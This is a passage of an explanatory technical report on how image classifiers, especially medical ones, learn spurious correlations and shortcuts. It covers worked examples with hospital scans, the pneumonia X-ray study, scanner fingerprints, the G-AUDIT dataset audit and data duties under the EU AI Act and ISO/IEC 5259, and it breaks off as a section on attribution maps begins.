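# Using explanations to find and correct spurious correlations in safety-critical AI

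## How a model can be accurate for the wrong reason

A machine-learning model learns from examples. Developers supply inputs, such as microscope images of tissue, along with the right answers (cancer or no cancer), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the answers. This procedure doesn't specify which features of the image the model should use. If most of the cancerous samples came from a hospital whose equipment gives its images a purple tint, the tint predicts cancer about as well as the cells do, and the trained model may respond to the tint. The link between tint and cancer is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the collected data but has no causal basis in the task. A model whose outputs depend on a spurious correlation has learned a shortcut, and the feature it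 relies on, here the tint, is called the confounder.

Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 1900s Germany that tapped out answers to arithmetic questions with a hoof. A commission of 13 people found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when the taps reached it, and Hans stopped when they relaxed. More ordinary performances would not have exposed this, because the cue always coincided with the right answer, so Pfungst had to test Hans without the cue.

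Similar cases occur in most fields that use trained models. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists skin-lesion classifiers that respond to a ruler in the picture, speaker-identification systems that recognize the microphone instead of the voice, and robots whose navigation depends on the simulator's floor texture and fails in real buildings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) treats shortcut learning as common to biological and artificial neural networks.

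*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how the data was collected. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background of a photograph predicts the kind of bird. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, the signature also predicts the kind of bird, but only because of how the photographs were collected. Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with the background, because a representative sample would still show waterbirds near water more often than other birds.

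In causal statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them vary together. Steinmann and colleagues would like the word to keep that meaning in machine learning. Much of the literature on shortcuts instead uses it for the misleading feature itself, and this report does the same below.

### One thousand scans

Suppose a developer has 1,000 tissue scans from two hospitals. Hospital A does mostly routine screening and hospital B mostly treats cancer, so nearly all the healthy scans come from A and nearly all the cancerous ones from B. Suppose the trained model uses only the tint that distinguishes one hospital's scans from the other's.

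| Group | Scans | Model's output | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital A | 490 | healthy | 100% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 10 | cancer | 0% |
| Cancer, hospital A | 10 | healthy | 0% |
| Cancer, hospital B | 490 | cancer | 100% |

A group is all the examples that share a class and a value of the confounder. The model gets 980 of the 1,000 scans right, an overall accuracy of 98%. Average-group accuracy, the mean of the four figures in the last column, is 50%. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of them, is 0%. Overall accuracy is high because the two failing groups make up only 2% of the scans, but the model misses every cancer at hospital A.

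Testing the model on scans held back from training, the usual safeguard, does not reveal this problem. A random 200 of these scans will contain about 98 healthy ones from A, 98 cancerous ones from B and two from each of the small groups, so the model scores about 196 out of 200, or 98% again. A model that examined the cells and erred on 2% of scans in every group would get the same score. Testing on 10,000 more scans gathered in the same way would only make the estimate more precise, because those scans carry the same link between hospital and disease. Splitting the results by hospital and diagnosis would reveal the model's 0% accuracy on the small groups, but somebody has to suspect the hospital first. Even then, with two scans in a group, a single correct answer moves that group's accuracy by 50 points.

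A distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use, exposes the failure. If a new site's scans are evenly split between the two tints among both sick and healthy patients, accuracy there falls to chance, 50%. Overall accuracy can still mislead after a shift. If every scanner at the new site shares hospital A's tint, and one patient in a hundred has cancer, the model outputs "healthy" every time and is 99% accurate.

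Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran almost exactly this experiment with real images. They took 1,000 images from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of healthy tissue and breast-cancer metastases. The images came from two hospitals whose images differ in colour, and the four groups made up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the sample. They trained a standard image network on 800 images and kept 200 for validation, which they used to choose the best version of the model. The model scored 100% on the training images and 99% on the validation images. On a separate test set of 6,800 images, split equally among the four groups, its accuracy averaged 55.3% across the groups and was 9.2% in the worst group.

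The results on their simplest dataset were even closer to the invented figures. The class was the brightness of a small square, and the confounder was the brightness of the background. The model reached 97.5% accuracy on validation, but on the balanced test its average-group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. Models can rely on a shortcut to different degrees. With blond hair as the class and gender as the confounder, which is much harder to read off an image than brightness, average-group test accuracy was 72.7% and worst-group accuracy was 38.2%. Another dataset contained a correlation that nobody had introduced deliberately. The task was to tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. That model reached 89.3% accuracy on validation and 48.1% in its worst test group.

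A bigger dataset doesn't solve this problem by itself. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a hair-colour model on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, including 1,387 of blond men, the smallest group. The model was 94.8% accurate on ordinary test data but only 41.1% accurate on its worst group.

### Why training finds the shortcut

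Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average error over the training examples,

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for the i-th input, yᵢ is the right answer and n is the number of examples. Every example counts equally, so large groups dominate the sum, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out. In the scans, a model that uses only the tint makes 20 errors. A model halfway to recognising cancer, right nine times out of ten, makes 100. Judged by average error, the tint is much the better bet until recognition of the cells becomes very good indeed.

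A large network can memorise the remaining 20 exceptions. The models that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the training examples of even their worst groups, but this accuracy on rare cases did not carry over to new ones. Once the training error is close to zero, further training does little to make the model rely on the cells.

Average error does not fully explain which features a network learns, because networks rely on the easy feature even when a harder one predicts the answer equally well. This is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each training image: a 0 always came with a car, and a 1 always with a truck. Either half was enough to give the answer. They tried larger networks, several forms of regularisation (constraints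 that discourage overfitting) and combinations of many networks, but in every case the output depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change it. On artificial data with one simple feature and several complex ones, scrambling the simple feature reduced the models' scores to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones left the scores perfect.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this can happen in a small network. Their inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The right answer depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry is informative alone and the network has to combine them. The third entry is the confounder, which matches the answer in all but a fraction λ of cases (λ would be 0.02 for the scans). Early in training, the weight on the third entry grows exponentially.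 Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. The error shrinks, and so do the updates to the weights, so the weights that would combine the first two entries stay small. As the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the confounder agrees with the answer and to 0 where it disagrees. This happens even with about as many training examples as would be enough to learn the true rule without the confounder.

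The theorem covers two-layer networks and assumes that λ shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, which makes the correlation extreme. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) makes a different simplification and reaches a compatible result. It finds that when the spurious feature is frequent and stronger than the real one, the part of the output that depends on the spurious feature settles much sooner.

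How much data would it take to get past the shortcut? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training answers. A rule p costs

L(p) + N × D(p)

bits, where L(p) is the length of the rule itself, N is the number of examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. Simple rules win when N is small and accurate ones win when N is large. For the scans, the tint leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty per answer. A rule that read the cells perfectly would leave none, and would therefore save about 141 bits over 1,000 scans. So it wins only if its description is no more than 141 bits longer than that of the tint rule, roughly eighteen characters of plain text. It is hard to imagine a description of cancerous tissue that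 short, unless the model starts out with relevant knowledge. With a million scans the allowance rises to about 141,000 bits.

Real networks are not ideal compressors, so these figures are illustrative at best. But in tests on coloured, watermarked digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that, with enough data, learning complicated cues specific to each data source becomes worthwhile, so a model that had been relying on the right feature can move away from it.

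The strength of simplicity bias varies with the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers, the procedures that update the weights. Plain gradient descent did better than the newer optimiser Muon when a misleading pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the paired digits and photographs, and finds networks that do respond to the photograph by using a spectral analysis to pick out the most important features.

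### What "spurious" means

Researchers use "spurious" in different senses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 (4%) that used the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal. Papers more often called a correlation spurious because it does not generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is socially or ethically harmful (28%) or is not one a human would use (18%). Many papers gave several of these reasons, and all of them can apply to a single case. For example, one pneumonia detector responded to the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray, and the token's position differed between hospitals.

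This report uses the causal sense of "spurious correlation", in which the task determines which causes count. If the task were to identify a bird's habitat, the water in the photograph would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction. The causal sense can be applied before anything has gone wrong, whereas a failure to generalise shows up only on data that somebody has thought to collect. It also covers a wide range of correlations. For example, moonlight and tides vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well. A spurious correlation therefore becomes a hazard only when a model depends on it and the link can break in use.

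### From suspicion to evidence

Test scores can fail to show whether a model is accurate for the wrong reason, so people use explanations, which are accounts of what an output depended on. An attribution map gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed version of the input for which the model gives a different answer. A concept vector is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that represents a concept such as "purple tint". Other methods trace an output back to the training examples that influenced it most. Language models can also write out reasoning before they answer, which readers may take as an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the output depended on, and none of these kinds is guaranteed to be faithful.

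This matters most in safety-critical applications, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone. These applications therefore need far more reliability than a few hundred test cases can demonstrate. Medical diagnosis and autonomous driving are standard examples. Delzer and Bender observe that medical data are often scarce, expensive and gathered with different equipment, which makes it more likely that one shortcut will dominate.

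The first step is to keep spurious correlations out of the training data, because a model can't learn a shortcut from a correlation that isn't there. Some will get through, so the next step is to inspect the trained model, first on single decisions and then across a whole dataset. Heatmaps for a few images can look reassuring only because those images lack the confounder. Explanations need checking before anyone acts on them, and a model's written reasoning needs separate checks. Repair comes after that, because most repair methods require someone to know what the confounder is. The repaired model then needs testing on each group separately. The results can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A car on public roads therefore needs a different argument from a system in an operating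 theatre.

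## Preventing shortcuts by collecting and auditing the data

Adding scans from other hospitals to stop a model from relying on one hospital's tint can make the problem worse. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained image networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new X-rays from the same two places and on X-rays from Indiana, a source not used in training.

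They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What ranked the X-rays | Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
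| The same model | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| The same model | NIH only | 0.733 |
| The same model | Indiana | 0.815 |
| Each hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the image | NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.861 |

The model did better on X-rays from the two hospitals together than on those from either one alone, because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861 without using the images. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each, so a network can easily produce this ranking.

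The score of 0.931 thus reflected recognition of the hospital as well as pneumonia. The Indiana score of 0.815 is a better estimate of performance at a new site, but it is imprecise. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew new training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals combined and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals combined but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Anyone choosing between these two models by the usual internal test would therefore have picked the one that performed worse in Indiana.

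### Specifying and collecting the data

A written specification should come before any data collection. It defines the task, the labels and the operational domain, which is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. It should also list suspected confounders. For chest X-rays, *RoentMod* gives a useful starting list: markers that differ between hospitals or wards; patient characteristics such as age, sex and body size; and medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

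The specification can also set a minimum size for each group. Suppose a developer expects an accuracy of about 90% and wants to know it to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence. That takes

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

test examples in every group. The two small groups in the table of 1,000 scans have ten each, before anyone sets scans aside for training.

Without a specification, each site tends to apply its own definitions, so the label depends on the site. This probably happened with the pneumonia data. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore come from the labelling. The term "opacity" on a chest X-ray also means different things in different countries, as Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona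 and colleagues (2025) point out in *In the Picture*. They recommend structured pilot studies, like those used in clinical trials, to settle how sites should acquire the data.

The specification should also cover the image format. Developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels because networks trained on ordinary photographs take images of that size. Zech and colleagues suspect that shrinking removes fine signs of disease but often leaves confounders visible, so models rely more on the confounders.

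Collecting data from several sites and devices gives a model the chance to learn what varies between them, but the pneumonia case shows that adding a site is not enough. Each site has to contribute examples of every class, in similar proportions if possible. The worst arrangement takes each class from a different source. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined X-rays of infected patients from one collection with X-rays of uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes the resulting confounding as close to the worst case and reports that models built this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts. The quality of curation also seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx,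 a widely used COVID-19 collection, but none in three professionally curated datasets.

Collecting data from more sites will not remove a confounder present at all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains accompany collapsed lungs in every hospital. A model that detects the drain can score well everywhere and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. The specification has to address this case directly, for example by requiring X-rays taken before treatment.

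### Recording metadata and splitting the data

Metadata describe how each example was produced: the site, the ward, the device, its settings and software, the date, how the image was processed, and the source of the label. If the people collecting the data don't record these details, nobody can later check whether they predict the label.

Zech and colleagues found this problem within a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). They discovered why the network could do this only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. If the data had included a column for the manufacturer,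 they could have found this with a simple table.

Recording the make and model of each device may not be enough, because a network can learn to distinguish between scanners of the same model. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. This can reveal blood oxygen levels. They examined four MSOT Acuity Echo scanners, which differed in sensor noise, laser energy and broken or mistimed sensors, among other things. After they applied a series of corrections to patients' images from two of these scanners, a network trained to identify which scanner had produced each image reached an AUC of 1.0. Even on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUC was 0.98 when the network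 received all the laser wavelengths.

These two scanners were different versions of the model, one with European regulatory marking and one without, so some of the difference may come from the version rather than the individual machine. Still, recording the serial number takes almost no effort. The date should also be recorded because, as Bender and colleagues note, sensors degrade and software changes. If a study enrols its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, the state of a single scanner can come to predict the disease.

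Detailed metadata can make patients easier to identify, even in anonymised data. A developer may therefore have to restrict access to some columns. This is a drawback, but removing those columns would prevent the checks that follow.

Once the metadata exist, developers can divide the data into training and test sets. They should put all of a patient's images in the same set. NIH's 112,120 X-rays came from only 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 each. Suppose a developer instead assigns each image at random, with a 70% chance of it going into the training set. If one image of a patient with four X-rays lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The model can then score well by recognising the patient's ribs or pacemaker. This is called leakage, because information from the test data reaches the training process and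 inflates the test score. Zech and colleagues avoided it by separating the patients at NIH and Mount Sinai into fixed training, tuning and test groups.

Splitting the data by patient does not separate hospitals, so X-rays from the same hospital still appear in both the training and test sets. All data from at least one site should therefore stay out of training, as Indiana's did. That data should also play no part in any choice about the model, including which version is best, because it would then no longer provide an independent test.

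Testing at a held-out site is still an imperfect check. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warn that external testing alone may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut can work at other hospitals. If a site has very few cases of the disease, as Indiana's did, the score has a wide margin of error. Scores can also differ between sites for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as cleaner labels or more obvious cases at the new site, so comparing the two scores does not prove whether the model used a shortcut.

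### Breaking known correlations by design

If the specification or metadata shows a correlation between the label and a confounder, the developer can try to remove the confounder's trace from the inputs or to remove the correlation, and the photoacoustic study tried both.

The corrections removed much of the visible difference between images from the two scanners. A statistical measure of how strongly the images depended on the scanner fell from 0.440 to 0.189. But the same measure for the disease (narrowed arteries in the legs) was only 0.043, so the images still depended more on the scanner than on the disease.

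Changing the composition of the data worked better. Bender and colleagues described the correlation between scanner and disease by the phi coefficient, φ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no correlation. For a table of two classes and two scanners it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √(product of the four row and column totals),

where a and d are the counts on one diagonal and b and c those on the other. The 1,000 scans give (490 × 490 − 10 × 10) / (500 × 500) = 0.96. Models trained on photoacoustic images with φ = 0 performed about equally on both scanners. A model trained with a φ of −0.5 did well as long as the test data had the same correlation, and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. The bias was already visible at a strength of 0.25. At full strength the models' predictions depended on the scanner alone.

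A correlation of 0.25 is modest. If both classes and both scanners are equally common, the scanner matches the disease status in 62.5% of cases instead of 50%. So little may have been enough partly because the disease was hard to detect (an AUC of about 0.77) and the scanner was easy to detect. Bender and colleagues expect that studies with subtler differences between devices, or an easier diagnosis, could tolerate a stronger correlation.

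The easiest way to balance a dataset is to discard examples from the large groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* did this with age in a chest X-ray dataset. It resampled the data into one version where patients with the condition differed in age from those without it by about a decade, and another where the ages roughly matched. The resampling altered no images and kept the condition equally common, but it left slightly fewer examples.

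The drawbacks are much greater for the 1,000 scans. The smallest groups have ten scans each, so a balanced set has only 40, and new correlations will appear by chance. A feature that is unrelated to cancer and present in half the scans has roughly a one in nine chance of correlating with cancer at a φ stronger than 0.25, in either direction. With 1,000 scans this would practically never happen. Discarding 960 scans to remove the link with the hospital could therefore introduce several other links as strong as the one that biased the photoacoustic models. Bender and colleagues also caution that discarding examples can make a model's predictions noisier when data are already scarce.

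Adding scans to the small groups is better than removing them from the large ones. With 480 more healthy patients from hospital B and 480 more cancer patients from hospital A, all four groups would have 490 scans. Collecting these scans may be slow, because hospital B sees few healthy people. Technicians can also scan the same tissue slides on both hospitals' machines, so that each slide appears with both machines' colours and the same label. This removes the correlation between cancer and the scanner, but not the correlation between cancer and the chemicals each hospital uses to stain its tissue. A new study can avoid the problem by setting a recruitment quota for each combination of device and diagnosis. Rebalancing can also repair a model after training, but it still needs examples from every group.

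All of this needs documenting, usually in a datasheet, a structured description of where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. The most useful parts for preventing shortcuts are the table of groups, the labelling rules, the exclusions and the confounders that the developers know about but could not remove. Without this information, later users unknowingly inherit those confounders. CheXpert, one of the largest public collections of chest X-rays, first appeared without a datasheet. Some of its creators later helped to write one, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that the original dataset does not link to it. They propose a continuously updated public record that connects datasets to whatever people discover about them afterwards. The first version covers 16 datasets and 24 such additions, including reports of shortcuts. Nobody yet checks the quality of the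 contributions.

### Auditing a dataset with G-AUDIT

A dataset may have dozens of metadata columns, and inspecting each by eye is slow. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) present G-AUDIT, a procedure that ranks the columns by shortcut risk before anyone trains a diagnostic model. G-AUDIT is based on the observation that an attribute can support a shortcut only if it predicts the label (utility) and the model can recover it from the input (detectability). The work, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2026.

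Utility requires only the metadata and the labels. It starts from the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the 1,000 scans, half the patients have cancer, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the hospital can name the diagnosis with a 2% chance of error, which leaves

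H(Y|A) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits.

The mutual information is therefore about 0.86 bits. G-AUDIT's measure adjusts this in two ways. It scales the result by the entropies, so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1, and it subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which grows with the number of categories. Neither adjustment changes much here, because the label and the hospital each have an entropy of exactly 1 bit and chance accounts for less than 0.001 bits, so the utility is also about 0.86. The scaling matters when a disease is rare. If one patient in a hundred had cancer, H(Y) would be only 0.08 bits, so even a perfect predictor would have a mutual information of 0.08 bits, which looks negligible, but its utility would be 1.

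Measuring detectability requires some training, though not of the diagnostic model. The auditor divides the dataset into several parts, trains a network on all but one to predict the attribute from the input, and applies it to the part left out. The auditor repeats this for each part, so that every example has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the true values of the attribute, scaled and adjusted in the same way.

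However, a network might infer the attribute from the disease. A network that recognised cancer perfectly could identify the correct hospital for 98% of the 1,000 scans, even if the two hospitals' images did not differ in colour. When the disease affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network for each label. In this example, one network would distinguish the hospitals using only cancerous scans and another using only healthy ones.

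Separating the data by label would be a mistake when the inputs cause the label, as when a patient's injuries and illnesses determine whether they survive. Suppose trauma and disease are unrelated in general, but either can kill. Among patients who died, those without trauma are more likely to have had the disease, so looking only at the dead creates a correlation between the two. In such cases, G-AUDIT trains a single network on all the data.

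Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label. They left out images with missing attribute values.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
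| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest-risk attributes describe the image rather than the patient. An image's height, for example, has no medical meaning, but it can reveal which camera or clinic produced the image. Drenkow and colleagues resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but the networks could still recover the original height.

Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no measurable link to malignancy in this dataset, so it offered no shortcut. A utility of zero doesn't show that a model will be equally accurate for all skin colours, because accuracy also depends on how many examples of each the dataset contains, which this kind of audit doesn't measure. Age has to be judged differently because skin cancer really is more common in older people. G-AUDIT can't distinguish a useful medical feature from a confounder, so a high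 score for both utility and detectability is a reason to ask a clinician which it is.

In a balanced dataset with a two-valued attribute, a utility of 0.05 means that the attribute matches the label about 63% of the time. This is almost exactly the strength of correlation (φ = 0.25) at which bias became visible in the photoacoustic models, so even a utility this small may be worth worrying about. The comparison is only rough, because the skin images aren't balanced and the year has more than two values.

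G-AUDIT has an optional step that converts an attribute's utility into a potential drop in AUC. The auditor adds an artificial attribute that any network can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position, and sets how often it agrees with the label. The auditor then trains a diagnostic model on these images and tests it twice, once with the watermark as in training and once with the watermark always indicating the wrong answer. The difference in AUC estimates the largest drop that an attribute with that utility could cause. For the riskiest attributes in the skin images, it was about 0.2.

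This figure is probably pessimistic for any one attribute, because real attributes are harder to detect than the watermark and a new clinic is more likely to weaken a correlation than to reverse it completely. But the figure covers only one attribute at a time, and several together could do more harm.

The other audits also pointed to how people had collected the data. In 5,201 extracts from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients, clinical specialty predicted the label better than race or sex did in two of three tasks. In the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. One can infer little about a patient's body from a missing temperature, but possibly a good deal about the staff's decisions.

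### Unrecorded confounders, and several at once

An audit covers only the attributes that somebody has recorded. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin images from two clinics, one of which saw more high-risk patients and often placed rulers in its photographs. The metadata probably includes the clinic, but it includes the rulers only if somebody has gone through the images and noted them. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* studied skin images from the ISIC archive in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. A standard classifier used the patches, and adding one next to a malignant lesion could change its answer to benign. None of the seven attributes in the G-AUDIT table records whether an image contains a patch.

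Developers can check for unrecorded confounders by training a model to predict something that the images should not reveal. Researchers at Dartmouth Health did this with more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a US study of osteoarthritis. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* reports that the models predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. The researchers traced such results to confounders including differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site.

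A test like this cannot identify the confounder. A good score may come from something other than the equipment, since beer drinking varies with age, sex and body size, and a knee X-ray may well reveal those. The test does show that a score well above chance isn't evidence of a medical connection. If the images predict beer drinking almost as well as they predict the disease, a developer has little reason to trust the disease prediction.

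The Dartmouth researchers also tried to remove the confounders, with only marginal success. Brandon Hill, one of the study's authors, said that when they prevented a model from learning one such element, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored." This happens for the same reason that the model first learned to use the tint. Suppose the tint matches the diagnosis in 98% of the scans and a pathologist's pen marks match it in 90%. The tint gives the lower error, and the pen marks add little. If developers then balance the hospitals, the tint matches the diagnosis in only 50% of the scans. The pen marks become the easiest good predictor, and a model that had barely used them may come to depend on them.

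The number of groups grows too fast to balance every confounder at once. With two classes and k confounders that each take two values, there are 2^(k+1) groups. Three confounders make 16 groups, with about 60 scans in each if the 1,000 scans were spread evenly. Ten confounders make 2,048 groups, which is more than the number of scans.

Auditing confounders separately has a related problem, because weak confounders can add up. If nine unrelated attributes each matched the label 63% of the time, an audit would give each a utility of about 0.05, but a model that took a majority vote of all nine would be right about 79% of the time. Real attributes overlap (the year, height and width of the skin images may all reflect the camera), so the gain would usually be smaller. An auditor can roughly gauge the combined effect by training a simple model to predict the label from all the metadata, without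 the images. Zech and colleagues' hospital-only ranking, which had an AUC of 0.861, was a test of this kind with a single attribute.

Shortcuts can also come from outside the developer's dataset, because developers of medical models usually start from a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection of images. *In the Picture* cites evidence that networks first trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, are more sensitive to shortcuts than networks first trained on radiology images. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that a shortcut in a widely used pre-trained model can spread to many tasks. An audit of the developer's own images would not cover the data used to pre-train the model.

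Careful data work lowers the risk of a shortcut but does not rule it out. Developers should address confounders in order of the harm they could do, starting with those that are easy to detect, strongly linked to the label and likely to differ in the setting where the system will operate.

### What the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 5259 require

Much of this work will become a legal duty in the European Union. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the training, validation and test data of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must have suitable practices for design choices, data collection and origin, labelling and cleaning. They must state what they assume the data measure, identify gaps in the data, and examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently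 representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose, and must reflect the setting in which the system will operate.

Article 10 doesn't mention shortcuts, and representative data can still contain a spurious correlation. The 1,000 scans may represent the patients of both hospitals perfectly. The duty to examine the data for biases comes closest to covering the tint, since a model that misses every cancer at hospital A clearly affects health. The article sets no method or numerical threshold for that examination. A G-AUDIT ranking and a table of groups would be reasonable evidence that the developer had done it, but the developer would still have to explain why those were the right attributes to check.

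The duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the deadline for the uses listed in Annex III moved back 16 months, to 2 December 2027. These uses include recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the deadline is August 2028. The original Act put medical devices in this second category, so the later date applies to most diagnostic software. The data-governance duties themselves did not change. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly provided more time.

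ISO/IEC 5259 is a voluntary international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 defines the terms. Part 2 sets out characteristics of data quality, including accuracy, completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness, and ways to measure them. Part 3 contains requirements for managing quality from the planning of a dataset to its retirement. Part 4 describes the processes, including labelling, and Part 5 covers oversight by an organisation's leadership. Each organisation chooses the measures that suit its purpose and sets its own targets.

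That freedom makes the choice of measure important. Of the 1,000 scans, 500 are healthy and 500 cancerous, and each hospital supplied 500. A developer who measured the balance of diagnosis and hospital separately would find both perfect, because the problem appears only in their combination. Bender and colleagues similarly point out that balancing the diagnoses does not help if they remain unevenly divided between scanners. An organisation that uses the series to prevent shortcuts therefore needs to set a minimum number of examples for each combination of label and suspected confounder.

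## Explaining single decisions

Developers can inspect a trained model one output at a time. Suppose a model has classified a mole as malignant from a photograph that includes a ruler. Attribution maps, counterfactual explanations and influential training examples can each help show whether the ruler affected the classification, but each exposes some shortcuts well and others poorly.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

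Linear models are the easy case. They multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, so an input's contribution is its weight times its value, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* points out. Suppose a model computes

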